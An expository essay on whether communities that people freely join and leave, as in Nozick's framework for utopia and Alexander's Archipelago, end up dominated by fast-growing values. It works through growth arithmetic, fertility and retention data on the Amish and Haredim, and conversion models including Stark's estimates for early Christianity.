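# Unequal growth and selection among communities that people freely join and leave

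## The framework of free communities and the argument from unequal growth

Philosophers have never agreed on what the best society would be like, and one response is to stop looking for a single answer. On this view, a good future has many communities, each with its own way of life, under a small set of common rules. Anyone may found a community, join one that will accept them, or leave, and no community may use force against another. This arrangement is called a free-association framework. Part of its appeal is that people with opposed ideals can all agree to it, because it settles none of the questions that divide them.

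The argument from unequal growth is an objection to arrangements of this kind. Communities differ in how many children their members have, how many outsiders they recruit, how much they save and how readily they settle new land. Small differences compound, so after enough generations most people, or most wealth or territory, could belong to the communities that grew fastest, without anyone breaking a rule or planning the result. This is selection, a change in the mix of values that happens because people with some values multiply, or last, better than people with others. The worry is that peaceful selection favours expansionist values, which lead people to seek more followers, wealth or territory, as an end or as a means. The economist Robin Hanson has extended this reasoning to a race for unclaimed stars.

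### Nozick's framework for utopia

The best-known framework of this sort is in Part III of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In the first two parts, Nozick, an American philosopher, argues that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which does no more than protect life, liberty, property and contracts. In the third, he tries to show that such a state could also inspire people, and he begins with a thought experiment.

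Nozick proposes a thought experiment in which you can imagine any world you would like to live in, with whatever inhabitants you please. Every rational creature in it has the same power, and may either stay or imagine another world and leave for it. Nozick calls a world that everyone may leave an *association*, and a world that forbids some of its inhabitants to leave an *east-berlin*. An association is stable when no member can imagine another association that they would rather belong to and believe would be stable. Someone who imagines himself an absolute monarch soon rules nobody, because his subjects would all prefer the same world without him. Associations compete for members much as firms compete for workers, and Nozick concludes that each person receives what their presence is worth to the others, unless everyone in a world accepts some other principle of division.

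Nozick also notes that free movement can produce runaway growth. Suppose a community of *n* members produces a total benefit of *n*². Divided equally, that gives each member *n*, so everybody gains by moving to a larger community, and communities "expand indefinitely". He uses this example only to show that his conditions do not yet guarantee a stable group of finite size, but it is a small instance of the problem that later critics raise.

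Another of Nozick's precautions bears on it more directly. He forbids the imaginer to describe people in ways that the imaginer knows will make them want the world they are in. Otherwise, you could imagine people who want above all to live in your world, even as slaves. Nozick also considers the case of giving people a past that conditions them to want that world. Actual communities do something similar whenever they bring up children. In the model, nobody is born or brought up, and populations come from imagining and moving, so the model omits the most common way for a community to grow.

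The model's real counterpart is a society of many communities that people can enter if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and reshape. Nozick lists four ways in which it falls short of the model. The companions you would most like may not exist. Communities interfere with one another and need some way to settle disputes. Learning about other communities and moving to them takes effort and money, and some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. As Ralf Bader explains in *The framework for utopia*, people in the model stay in a community only if they can think of nothing better, but when moving is difficult or someone is coercing them, they may stay in one they consider second-best. Its stability then no longer shows that it serves them well.

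Nozick's more practical argument treats the framework as a filter. Nobody knows enough about human beings to design the best society from scratch, even if there is one. Filtering requires less knowledge, because it involves producing many candidates and rejecting those that fail. Under the framework, people try out communities and leave or change the ones they dislike, so some communities lose their members while others grow and are imitated. Nozick compares this process with biological evolution and thinks the framework is better in one respect, since people keep records and can retry a pattern that an earlier generation gave up. He adds that a filter's output depends on the candidates that go in and the qualities it selects against.

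The objection starts from that remark. Nozick's filter is people's choices about where to live. But the size of a community also depends on births and savings, which act as a second filter alongside the first and need not depend on whether anyone finds the life there good. Nozick writes that one pattern will prevail only if everyone voluntarily chooses to live by it. Selection could literally satisfy that condition if everyone alive at the end chose the pattern because the people who would have chosen otherwise had left few descendants.

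The theory also does not protect variety for its own sake. On Bader's reading, a diversity of communities matters only to the extent that people's preferences differ, and if preferences became uniform, utopia would consist of a single kind of community. A framework in which selection had left only one set of values would therefore pass Nozick's test. Anyone who thinks this outcome is bad needs a standard from outside the model.

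Nozick sorts utopians by what they would do about people who disagree with them. *Imperialistic* utopians would force everyone into one pattern of community. *Missionary* utopians also want everyone to live in one pattern, but would use only persuasion. *Existential* utopians hope that their pattern will exist and remain viable, so that those who want it can have it. Nozick expects existential utopians to support the framework wholeheartedly and missionaries to support it without much admiring the variety it permits; only imperialists must oppose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes the framework as protecting communities' freedom to recruit members as well as individuals' freedom to come and go.

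So a missionary community that grows fast enough could get much of what an imperialist wants without coercing anyone. It is less clear how much this should trouble an existential utopian. In a 1978 magazine essay, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Nozick noted that about 6% of Israeli adults had chosen to live in kibbutzim, the country's collective settlements. An existential socialist could be content with 6% if that was enough people to keep the kibbutzim going. Nozick suspected that many socialists were not content, and that they were tempted to impose their vision on everyone because they expected too few volunteers.

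### Alexander's Archipelago

Scott Alexander reached a similar scheme from a different direction in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He asked what liberals should do about indirect harms, such as advertising that leads more people to smoke, when any attempt to forbid them restarts old fights over who may control whom. He answers with a fantasy in which a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any like-minded group large enough to start a colony. A common government, UniGov, forbids war between the communities, stops them from harming each other, for example through carbon emissions, and lets each decide how much outside media to admit. Anyone who wants to leave gets a free ticket from a UniGov embassy. A UniGov representative teaches every child a class about the other communities and how to reach them. People who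 use a high-tax community's schools and then move away may owe extra tax.

None of these rules limits births or the size of a community, though some affect growth indirectly. The rule on media slows recruitment, and the class and the free ticket make it harder for communities to keep children who would be happier elsewhere. In an aside about racially separate communities, Alexander imagines taxes that move money from richer communities to poorer ones, which would slow the growth of the richer ones' wealth. A zealous UniGov might treat rapid population growth as a harm to the neighbours, like carbon emissions, but Alexander does not propose this. Growth causes no trouble in the story because new communities sail to uninhabited land, so their expansion takes nothing from anyone. Alexander says that the real world has no such frontier.

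### The argument in steps

Stated with its premises apart, the objection runs as follows.

1. Communities differ in how fast they grow.
2. These differences follow from the communities' values.
3. Communities pass their values on to new members.
4. The differences persist.
5. The common rules do not correct them.
6. Therefore the values of the fastest-growing communities come to be the values of most people, or to govern most wealth or territory.

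The following sections examine the evidence on the first premise, which concerns birth, conversion, saving, and the prospect of copying digital minds. These need not favor the same communities. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, an online essay on how societies might avoid outgrowing their resources, describes nations that lose relative wealth and power because they spend too much on raising people and too little on building machines. For a time, such a nation could hold a rising share of the world's people and a falling share of its wealth. "Dominate" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies whether it refers to a share of people, wealth, or something else.

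The second premise separates selection for values from luck. If a community grows because it happened to settle the best soil, its values spread, but other values in the same place would have spread as well. The hard test is the history of farmers and settlers who displaced slower-growing societies, because land, crops and disease, rather than values, could explain the displacement.

The main measure for the third premise is retention, the fraction of a community's children or members who stay in it. The Amish are a much-studied case. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia*, a short guide to Nozick, also uses them as its example of a way of life that outsiders have no ground to disallow so long as it holds nobody captive. Retention also bears on the fourth premise, as does whether slower-growing communities can copy the methods of faster-growing ones. Research on group selection adds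 evidence about how long differences between societies last when people and ideas move among them.

The fifth premise is true of Nozick's and Alexander's rules as they wrote them, and fixed shares or limits on growth would make it false by design. The correction could also come from something other than the common rules. In one future in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, defence is so strong that a community can limit its own population and still hold off would-be invaders and immigrants. A fast-growing neighbour then fills its own land and can expand no further, so its share of people may rise but its share of territory does not change.

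Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion is about the *fastest-growing* values, while the objection is about *expansionist* ones. A community might grow because its members are kind to strangers, without any wish to grow. The objector therefore also needs to claim that communities that aim at growth will in the long run outgrow those that get it as a by-product. This is plausible where growth takes sacrifice, but much less obvious where communities grow because they are pleasant to live in. Nozick could also accept every step and still call the rules fair, because he denies that unequal effects alone make a state non-neutral.

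### The arithmetic of shares

Take two communities. The slower grows at a rate *g* per year and the faster at *g* + *d*, where *d* is its growth advantage. Let *s* be the faster community's share of all people. The odds of that share, *s*/(1 − *s*), are the ratio of the faster population to the slower one. Over *t* years the first grows by a factor of e^((*g*+*d*)*t*) and the second by e^(*gt*). When one divides the two, *g* cancels:

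odds after *t* years = odds at the start × e^(*dt*)

If the faster-growing community begins with 1% of people and has a growth advantage of two percentage points a year, the ratio of its members to everyone else starts at 1/99 and must reach 1 for it to hold half. That takes ln(99)/0.02 years, or about 230. The rise from half to 99% takes another 230. The starting share matters little, since a community that begins a hundred times smaller, at 0.01%, takes only twice as long to reach half, about 460 years. Halving the advantage also doubles the time, and with an advantage of a tenth of a point the 1% community needs about 4,600 years.

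The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, persistence, because 230 years is seven or eight generations. When the advantage varies, the exponent is its total over the years. If the advantage starts at two points and halves every fifty years, the total never exceeds about 1.44, the odds never grow by more than a factor of about 4.2, and a community that began with 1% of people levels off at about 4%. For that community to reach half of people, its advantage would have to take about 160 years or more to halve. Present growth rates alone are not enough to determine whether any real community's advantage declines that slowly.

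With more than two communities, each one's share rises while it grows faster than the average and falls once the average growth rate overtakes its own. Imagine a large community that does not grow, a second with 1% of people that grows by 1% a year, and a third with 0.01% that grows by 2% a year. In the third century, the second community is still larger than the third and gaining share, so an observer could mistake it for the eventual winner. After about 460 years each holds a third of people, and the second community's share then declines towards zero.

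### What departures do to the result

So far nobody has left. Now let a fraction *m* of the faster community move to the slower one each year, and assume that those who move take on the slower community's rate of growth. The faster community then grows at *g* + *d* − *m*. The two together grow at *g* + *d* × *s*, because a move between them leaves the total unchanged and only the fraction *s* enjoys the extra growth. A community's share changes at its own growth rate minus the rate of the whole, so *s* grows at a proportional rate of

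(*g* + *d* − *m*) − (*g* + *d* × *s*) = *d*(1 − *s*) − *m*

The first term shrinks as the faster community makes up more of the average it is compared with, while the loss *m* stays the same. The two balance at *s* = 1 − *m*/*d*. If *m* is at least *d*, the expression is negative at every positive share, so the faster community's share falls towards zero from any starting level. With *d* at 2% and *m* at 0.5%, its long-run share is 75%.

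| Years | Nobody leaves | 0.5% leave each year | 1% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 6.9% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| 200 | 35.5% | 16.0% | 6.6% |
| 300 | 80.3% | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| 400 | 96.8% | 63.4% | 26.4% |
| 500 | 99.6% | 72.1% | 37.6% |
| Long run | 100% | 75% | 50% |

*Share of all people in a community with a two-point growth advantage.*

Free exit matters so much to the argument because it can let the slower community keep a fixed share of the population permanently. Without departures, any lasting growth advantage, however slight, ends in near-total dominance by the faster community. In the 75% case, the slower community's original families become a vanishingly small part of it, and nearly all its members eventually descend from people who left the faster community. Its values last because some people in each generation of outsiders want them and join.

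Annual rates make the departures look smaller than they are. If a group loses 0.5% of its members a year, about 14% will have left after thirty years. To cancel a two-point advantage in annual growth, about 45% would have to leave in the same time.

A right to leave does not fix *m*. Alexander doubts that people make much use of it. Americans can move to another state just by driving there, but few do so for political reasons, because property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are. Some of his rules would raise *m*, especially the free ticket and the children's class. The extra tax on movers and the communities' power to refuse immigrants would lower it, though the capital takes anyone. A low *m* can mean that members are happy or that they would lose their families by leaving, and the formula gives the same result either way. The difference matters a lot for judging the framework,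 as Bader's point about second-best communities implies.

Departures are also a weaker safeguard than the formula suggests, because *m* need not stay constant. Among fast-growing communities, those that lose the fewest members grow most, so selection also favors retention. A society might begin with many communities that lose members readily and end with a few that lose hardly any. Recruitment weakens the safeguard further. If a fixed fraction of outsiders joins the faster-growing community every year, its share never falls to zero, whatever *m* is.

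The assumption about people who move may also fail. Someone who leaves a strict sect but still has seven children, and raises them to want seven each, reduces the sect's share of the population without making the habit of having large families less common. Counting members and counting values can therefore give different results. The Price equation, an accounting method from evolutionary biology discussed under group selection, separates the two.

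### Numbers, shares and a fixed total

Because *g* cancels, the share formula gives the same result whether the overall population grows or shrinks. Suppose the slower community starts with 990,000 people and the faster with 10,000, the growth advantage stays at two percentage points a year, and nobody leaves. If the slower community grows by 1% a year, each community has about 9.9 million members after 230 years. If it shrinks by 1% a year, each has about 99,000. The slower community's share falls from 99% to half in both cases. An existential utopian, who wants a viable community, has a serious complaint only about the second case, while a missionary has lost ground in both.

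When the total population is fixed, one community can gain share only if the other loses members. Thomas Malthus gave the classic account of such limits in 1798. In the simplified version in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), resources grow linearly while population grows exponentially, so population soon presses against what the resources can support, and the resulting poverty checks further growth. Suppose the limit allows a million people in all and lowers both communities' growth rates by the same amount. Average growth must then be zero, so the slower community shrinks at a rate of *d* × *s*. Starting when the faster community has 1% of people, the slower one loses 0.02% of its members a year at first and 1% a year by the time the two are equal in size. After 460 years it has about 10,000 members left.

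Whether the limit affects both equally depends on who owns what. Under Nozick's rules, doubling its membership does not entitle a community to its neighbour's fields. It can buy them if it has saved enough, or persuade the neighbours to join. Otherwise it must live more densely on its own land, and the poverty Malthus described then falls on that community and slows its growth. Growth may still bring a community more votes in a common government and more of the land that nobody yet owns, since votes usually go by headcount and unclaimed land may go to whoever gets there first.

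## Growth by birth: family size and keeping children in the community

Most communities get most of their new members by raising them. How fast they grow this way depends on how many children each woman has and on retention. Take a community of 100 women and 100 men who marry one another. If each woman has *F* children, the 200 adults have 100*F* children between them, or *F*/2 for each adult. If a fraction *r* of the children stay, then

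adults in the next generation ÷ adults in this one = (*F*/2) × *r*

The formula leaves out outsiders who join. It also leaves out children who die before they can have children of their own, though such deaths are rare in rich countries today.

A community with six children per woman and 85% retention grows to about 3 × 0.85 = 2.55 times its size in a generation. A society whose women average 1.6 children shrinks to 0.8 of its size, even if nobody leaves. If the community began with 1% of all people, it would overtake such a society in a little over four generations.

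The community's advantage disappears when retention falls to about 27%, where 3 × *r* equals 0.8. The community stops growing in absolute numbers at 33% retention, and between those two figures it shrinks more slowly than the society around it. The 27% threshold applies only while the community is small, because departures limit a large community's share more tightly. If the people who leave adopt the society's family size, a community with 85% retention levels off at about 80% of all people.

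Parents' average age when their children are born also affects annual growth, because the formula gives growth per generation. Growth by a factor of 2.55 per generation is 3.1% a year if that age is thirty, and 3.7% if it is twenty-five.

### The Amish

The Amish are North American Christians who travel by horse and buggy and restrict their use of modern technology. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their number at 421,200 in June 2026, up from 318,390 in 2017. It attributes nearly all of this growth to families having five or more children on average and at least 85% of children staying in the community. With five children per woman and 85% of them staying, the population would multiply by about 2.1 each generation, or grow about 2.6% a year if a generation lasts 29 years. Actual growth since 2017 was 3.1% a year, which would take nearly six children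 per woman at the same retention rate.

Elizabethtown College repeats the usual summary that the Amish population doubles about every twenty years. Doubling would take 22 years at the average growth rate since 2017, and 28 years at last year's rate of about 2.5%. Last year's rate is weak evidence of a slowdown, because it covers a single year and rests on estimates compiled from almanacs, newsletters and local informants.

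Amish retention partly reflects choice, since people join the church as young adults. But schooling normally ends after the eighth grade, and members who leave after baptism may face shunning, so the 85% retention rate reflects both how content people are and how hard it is to leave.

### Israel's Haredim

Israel's Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are a larger and better-documented case, though researchers disagree about how many there are. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, count 1.31 million, or 12.9% of Israelis, using an algorithm that identifies Haredim from administrative records such as those on schooling and residence. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, give 1.45 million, or 14.3%. The difference equals about three years of Haredi growth.

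According to Regev and Miletzky, Haredi women have 6.2 children on average, and 13.5% of young Haredim leave. That is 3.1 children per parent, of whom 86.5% stay, so each generation is about 2.7 times as large as the last. This implies growth of about 3.4% a year, close to the 3.45% that they report after allowing for people who leave and join. Non-Haredi Jewish Israelis average 2.3 children per woman, which is unusually high for a rich country, and their population grows by about 1.5% a year. The Haredi population therefore grows about two percentage points a year faster.

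Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics has projected, in its medium forecast, that Haredim will make up 32% of the population in 2065. Regev and Miletzky do not expect this to happen. Their own projections depend on Haredi fertility over the next forty years:

| Births per Haredi woman, average to 2065 | Haredim in 2065 | Share of Israel's people |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 (current level) | 5.1 million | 23% |
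| 5.8 | 4.7 million | 21% |
| 5.4 | 4.1 million | 19% |
| 5.0 | 3.8 million | 18% |

*Projections by Regev and Miletzky.*

Regev and Miletzky's smaller forecast for the Haredi population explains only about half of the gap between their Haredi share of 23% and the official 32%. The rest comes from their larger forecast for other Israelis. The official forecast, as Cahaner and Malach chart it, has 6.4 million Haredim and 13.5 million other Israelis in 2065. Regev and Miletzky make the generous assumption that the non-Haredi population will keep growing at today's rates for forty years, which implies about 17.5 million people.

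It is too early to say whether the official forecast that Haredim will make up 16% of Israelis in 2030 has failed. By Cahaner and Malach's count they are on course for that share, while Regev and Miletzky's figures imply about 14%. The gap is wider for 2050. A newer study by the Israel Democracy Institute, which also publishes Cahaner and Malach's report, projects a share of almost one in four, according to Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*. Regev and Miletzky's growth rates would give about 18%. Both institutes behind these figures are involved in the public debate about Haredim. The Israel Democracy Institute promotes Haredi integration, and the preface to Regev and Miletzky's report objects to the use of such data to portray Haredim as a threat to the country.

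A community's share of the population is also a poor guide to its share of votes or income. Cahaner and Malach report that the two main Haredi parties raised their combined share of the vote from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022, though one of them, Shas, also attracts voters who are not Haredi. Net income per person in Haredi households is about half that of other Jewish households, so the Haredi share of income is well below the Haredi share of the population.

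### The Shakers

At the other extreme, the Shakers, a Protestant sect whose founders arrived in America in 1774, were celibate. Their *F* was zero, so no level of retention could produce a second generation. They grew by converting adults and taking in orphans, many of whom left when they grew up, and reached several thousand members before the Civil War. Recruitment then declined, and only a handful of Shakers remain, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine. Even so, they have outlasted most of the American communes founded in the same period, including many whose members had children.

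A milder form of the same problem affects religious Americans as a whole. Christianity Today calculates that religious women in the United States would need 2.44 children each to make up for the people who leave religion. In 2019 they had 1.8 or 1.9, a rate at which religious communities would shrink by about a quarter each generation. Women who attend services weekly had 2.1, which is also too few. Only some religious communities have high birth rates, and a group can have more children than its secular neighbours and still shrink.

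### Births and conversions among American Protestants

The Amish and Haredim are extreme cases, and ordinary churches differ much less in family size. Over the twentieth century, though, American Protestants moved in large numbers from "mainline" denominations, such as the Methodists and Episcopalians, to conservative ones, such as the Southern Baptists. A popular explanation was that strict churches were winning converts from lenient ones.

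Hout, Greeley and Wilde, in *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States*, tested this with the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about both the religion they grew up in and their current one. That let them separate the effect of births from the effect of switching for people born between 1903 and 1973. In the version they published in 2001, they found that conservative women's larger families and earlier childbearing explained about three-quarters of the shift from mainline to conservative Protestantism. Mainline Protestants had not become more likely to convert to conservative churches, so such conversions could not explain the change. Much of the rest came from better retention, as fewer people raised in conservative churches moved to mainline ones.

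This is good evidence that selection by birth can change the mix of values in an open society, even when people move freely in both directions and no insular sect is involved. It also shows how easily people at the time can misread the cause. Most of the conservative churches' growth came from births, but people who saw these churches filling up inferred that their message had become more persuasive.

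### Models of inherited fertility

Selection by birth can continue only if children resemble their parents, either in family size or in the values that lead to large families. Several researchers have modelled the effects of this resemblance.

In *Religion, fertility and genes* (2011), the economist Robert Rowthorn assumes that culture alone determines family size, that religious people have more children, and that a gene makes its carriers more likely to become or remain religious. People who leave religion take the gene with them and adopt small families. Defection slows the gene's spread and lowers the share of people who end up religious. But even with a high rate of defection, the gene becomes predominant in the long run, as long as religious people keep having more children and mostly marry one another. If he is right, retention should rise over time, because each generation contains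 more people disposed to stay. However, the gene is hypothetical, and the model assumes the fertility gap without explaining why it should last for the many generations that the result requires.

Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist (2014) allowed for influences beyond the family. In their first model (summarized in the Royal Society's *A fertile future?*, 2014), children inherit a preference for a large or a small family, but can act on it only if one of their randomly chosen role models lives that way. At the start, most people would prefer a small family but have no role model for one. Once a low-fertility way of life appears, it spreads quickly and births fall, much as they did in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. People who prefer large families then leave more descendants, and fertility rises again over the simulation's 25 generations. In a second model, where new ways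 of life keep appearing and some children do not share their parents' preferences, fertility still recovers, but not to its original level. The researchers concluded that low fertility can last "only through continuous cultural change" that keeps reducing births.

That condition may not be hard to meet. Wider schooling, reliable contraception and women's paid work arrived within a few generations of one another, and each gave people new reasons or means to have fewer children. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, adds that such models usually treat people as free to act on their preferences and equally able to learn about the alternatives. She points to conservative Anabaptists in the United States, the tradition that includes the Amish, whose norms block changes in family size but allow selected economic innovations. For them, the new lifestyles available outside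 may matter less than how far the community keeps its members from learning about or adopting them.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, turned the idea into a forecast. The United Nations model that they started from assumes that fertility in countries with small families will fluctuate around a long-term average. They replaced this assumption with an equation that animal breeders use:

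change in fertility per generation = *h*² × (average size of the family that a child comes from − average number of children per woman)

Here *h*² is heritability, the fraction of the variation in family size that is due to genetic differences. The expression in brackets is positive whenever families differ in size, because large families contain more of the children. A woman with six children counts once in the average for women and six times in the average for children. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts, which makes the difference exactly one child, whatever the average. With their *h*² of 0.3, fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation, or 0.05 every five years, without limit.

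This rule accounts for most of their results in countries where families are already small. European fertility was about 1.6 in the early 2010s, and seventeen steps of 0.05 bring it to 2.45 by the end of the century. Their median forecast is 2.46, against 1.83 in the United Nations model. They forecast a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, with less than a 5% chance that it will stop growing this century.

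So far, European fertility has fallen instead, to about 1.4 by 2024 according to the United Nations' more recent estimates. Collins and Page say that new cultural or environmental changes could delay the recovery, and a decade is short compared with a generation. But the missed forecast shows that selection is weak in their model, since a cultural shift that lowers fertility by 0.3 in ten years cancels a whole generation of it.

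The resemblance between parents and children in family size can also change over time. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after allowing for social and economic background, the link was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as in the generation of the late 1920s. Most studies of other developed countries had found a stable or rising correlation, so France may be an exception.

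### Whether insular groups will come to dominate

The political scientist Eric Kaufmann, in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), argued that secular populations with low birth rates will lose ground to strict religious groups that have many children and keep them. He is particularly interested in closed sects because their members marry one another and have little contact with outside culture. Robin Hanson takes a similar view on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He expects the world's mainstream culture to shrink for generations and insular, fertile subcultures like the Amish and Haredim to eventually replace it. At their average growth rate since 2017, the Amish would match the present population of the United States in about 215 years, and at last year's rate in about 270.

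In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso discuss the prospect that world population will peak and then fall. They do not expect high-fertility groups to prevent the fall, because children do not reliably copy their parents' family size and because birth rates in those groups have also been dropping.

The first of these reasons follows from the birth-and-retention formula. Suppose that some women have four children each, but only 45% of those children have large families themselves. The factor for this high-fertility group is 2 × 0.45 = 0.9, so the group shrinks. If everyone else, including those who leave the group, has 1.2 children, the high-fertility group settles at about 21% of the population while the total falls by 10% per generation. The population declines even though family size runs in families. For births to produce lasting growth, at least one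 group must keep its factor above one or gain enough recruits to make up the difference.

But the Amish and the Haredim are currently well above one, so this reason applies to them only if their fertility or retention falls a lot. It also concerns the size of the total population, while the argument from unequal growth is about each community's share of it, which can shift just as much when the total is shrinking.

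The second reason is therefore more important, and the best evidence for it comes from Israel. Regev and Miletzky report that Haredi fertility rose from 4.8 births per woman in 1955 to a peak of 7.3 in 2003, then fell to 6.2 in 2020 and was still 6.2 in 2023. The very large Haredi family is thus partly a product of the later twentieth century, when full-time religious study became the norm for men. Regev and Miletzky suggest that the decline may reflect housing costs, cuts in child allowances and women's move into more demanding jobs. If so, Haredi growth depends partly on money and housing supplied by the rest of the country, which may become harder to sustain as the Haredi share of the population rises.

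Selection also occurs within Haredi society, because its Hasidic stream averages 7.0 births per woman and its Sephardic stream 5.3. If each stream kept its present fertility and lost the same fraction of its children, the more fertile streams would become a larger share of the Haredi population, raising its average by about 0.1 births per woman in a generation. But the actual average fell by 1.1 births per woman in seventeen years.

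Israel's Arab citizens show how far such a decline can go. For most of the 1970s their fertility was higher than that of the Haredim. It fell from 6.2 births per woman in 1973, the same as the Haredi figure today, to 2.6 in 2022. A forecaster who extended the trends of 1973 would have picked the wrong group as Israel's fastest-growing. The comparison is limited because Arab Israelis are not a sect organized to keep outside culture away. But the Haredim are becoming less insular in at least one respect. According to Cahaner and Malach, 69% of them now use the internet, up from 28% in 2008.

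Haredi fertility would still have to fall a long way to eliminate the group's growth advantage. At their present retention, Haredim averaging about 2.7 children per woman would grow as fast as a population with 2.3 children per woman and no departures. Kaufmann and Hanson can also reply that averages hide important differences between subgroups. If the less strict Haredim have smaller families and gradually leave, those who remain will be the ones whose way of life best withstands outside influence, and their growth could bring the average back up. This is possible, but it requires some subgroup to resist outside influence for many generations, and the modern record of any such group covers only a few.

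Descendants may also keep a community's name without keeping all of its values. More than three-quarters of Haredi women now have jobs, compared with about half in the early 2000s. Regev and Miletzky report that enrolment in state-run Haredi schools grew by 16% in the latest school year, which they attribute more to economic pressure than to a change of belief. If Haredim became a majority, they would have to staff the hospitals, army and tax office that other Israelis mostly staff now, so they could not all live as Haredim do today, though they might still call themselves Haredi.

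## Growth by conversion, and what AI persuasion changes

Communities also grow by recruiting adults. Growth by birth has a ceiling. If every woman had seven children and all of them stayed, a community with 25-year generations would grow by about 5% a year. Recruitment has no such ceiling, but each convert a community gains is a member lost to another, whereas a Haredi birth doesn't reduce the number of secular Israelis. A community that loses members to conversion may shrink until it is no longer viable. Recruitment also slows as it succeeds, because fewer people remain outside.

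### Conversion as contagion

The simplest model treats conversion like an infection. Suppose each member would win *b* new members a year if everybody they met were an outsider. Once the community holds a share *s* of all people, a fraction *s* of those they meet already belong, so each member wins only *b*(1 − *s*). If a fraction *m* of members leaves each year, membership grows at a proportional rate of

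*b*(1 − *s*) − *m*

This is the earlier formula for growth by birth with departures, except that *b* replaces the growth advantage *d*, so the community's share levels off at 1 − *m*/*b*. But *b* can be much larger than any difference in birth rates. If each member brings in one person every five years and nobody leaves, a community with 1% of people reaches half in about 23 years. With a two-percentage-point advantage from births, it would take about 230 years.

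Some people will never convert. *Nonequilibrium phase transitions and absorbing states* (2024) divides a society into committed believers, uncommitted believers and the unaffiliated, and notes that inflexible people can greatly change the outcome of such models. In the simple version above, a fraction *z* of people who never convert lowers the long-run share to 1 − *z* − *m*/*b*.

The contagion model has only one community that recruits. Abrams, Yaple and Wiener (2010), in *A mathematical model of social group competition*, let two groups compete, the religious and the unaffiliated, and made each group's pull depend on its size and its perceived usefulness. Let *x* be the unaffiliated share of people and *u* the perceived usefulness of being unaffiliated, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − *u* for religion. Then

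d*x*/d*t* = *c*(1 − *x*)*x*^*a* *u* − *cx*(1 − *x*)^*a*(1 − *u*)

Here *c* sets how readily people switch, and *a* sets how much a group's size matters. When *a* is 1, the equation reduces to *cx*(1 − *x*)(2*u* − 1), and the group that people find more useful eventually takes everyone, however small it was at the start. When *a* is above 1, a larger group can win even if people find it less useful. With *a* = 2 and *u* = 0.6, the unaffiliated win only if they start with more than 40% of people. When *a* is below 1, the groups coexist. With *a* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.6, the unaffiliated settle at 69%.

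Abrams and his co-authors fitted the equation to census data from 85 regions and found that values of *a* near 1 worked well. They then forecast that nearly 70% of Dutch people would be unaffiliated by the middle of the century, and that religion would tend to disappear in societies of this kind. The forecast deserves less confidence than the fit. The model leaves out births, which explained most of the shift among American Protestants. *An improved mathematical model of social group competition* (2011) made perceived usefulness depend on a group's size, and its equations also matched the available data but predicted a qualitatively different future. Both models could fit because the early part of an S-shaped curve is a poor guide to where it will level off.

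Abrams and colleagues simulated a society of two cliques in which ties within a clique were a hundred times as common as ties between them. The same group won as in a fully mixed society, but it took longer. If that is right, isolation only delays the outcome. But the model assumes that everyone agrees on how useful each group is, and closed communities work hard to keep their members from sharing outsiders' views on this.

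### Early Christianity

The sociologist Rodney Stark made the best-known estimate of growth by conversion in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). He guessed that there were 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and that their number grew by 40% a decade, or 3.4% a year. That gives 6.3 million by 300, about a tenth of the Roman Empire's people, and about 34 million by 350. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that earlier scholars had assumed Christianity spread through mass conversions, partly because they could not see how else a thousand people could have become tens of millions. Stark's calculation shows that steady growth could have produced the same increase.

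Stark chose the growth rate to connect a guess at the number of Christians in AD 40 to a guess at the number in AD 300, so its fit with those two numbers is no evidence for it. The rate does not depend much on the first guess. To reach 6 million by 300, Christians needed to grow by 28% a decade if there were 10,000 of them in AD 40, and by 53% if there were 100.

The classicist Roger Bagnall estimated how many Egyptians were Christian from the names in surviving papyri, which provides a partial check on Stark's curve. The two roughly agree, and Peter Turchin, who models historical change mathematically, points out that Stark did not know of Bagnall's figures when he drew the curve. The check is only partial because names tend to reflect what people's parents believed, and Egypt was one province among many.

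Specialists found many flaws in Stark's reasoning and objected to his uncritical use of ancient sources, according to the New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman in *How Fast Did Early Christianity Grow*. Ehrman still considers the calculations the most significant part of the book. The Roman historian Keith Hopkins also used the 40% figure, but Ehrman explains in *Were Christians Statistically Insignificant in the First 200 Years* that Hopkins did so only for the sake of argument, after checking that it was plausible. The figure is still not a measurement, and Ehrman thinks the real growth "must have gone in peaks and valleys".

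A constant rate must also fail eventually. At 40% a decade, Christians would have outnumbered the whole population of the empire before 370. The contagion model, with the same starting number and the same initial rate, gives a lower figure for the fourth century:

| Year | Constant 40% a decade | Slowing as outsiders run out |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 218,000 | 217,000 |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 5.7 million |
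| 350 | 33.9 million | 21.7 million |
| 400 | 182 million | 45 million |

*Number of Christians in an empire of 60 million people.*

Psephizo's *What will revival look like?* sets out Stark's suggestion that Christians were a majority by 350. That would therefore require growth that did not slow as pagans became scarcer. Imperial favour might have sustained this growth. Constantine supported the church from 312, which gave people new reasons to join, and later emperors banned pagan worship, though a free-association framework would forbid such a ban.

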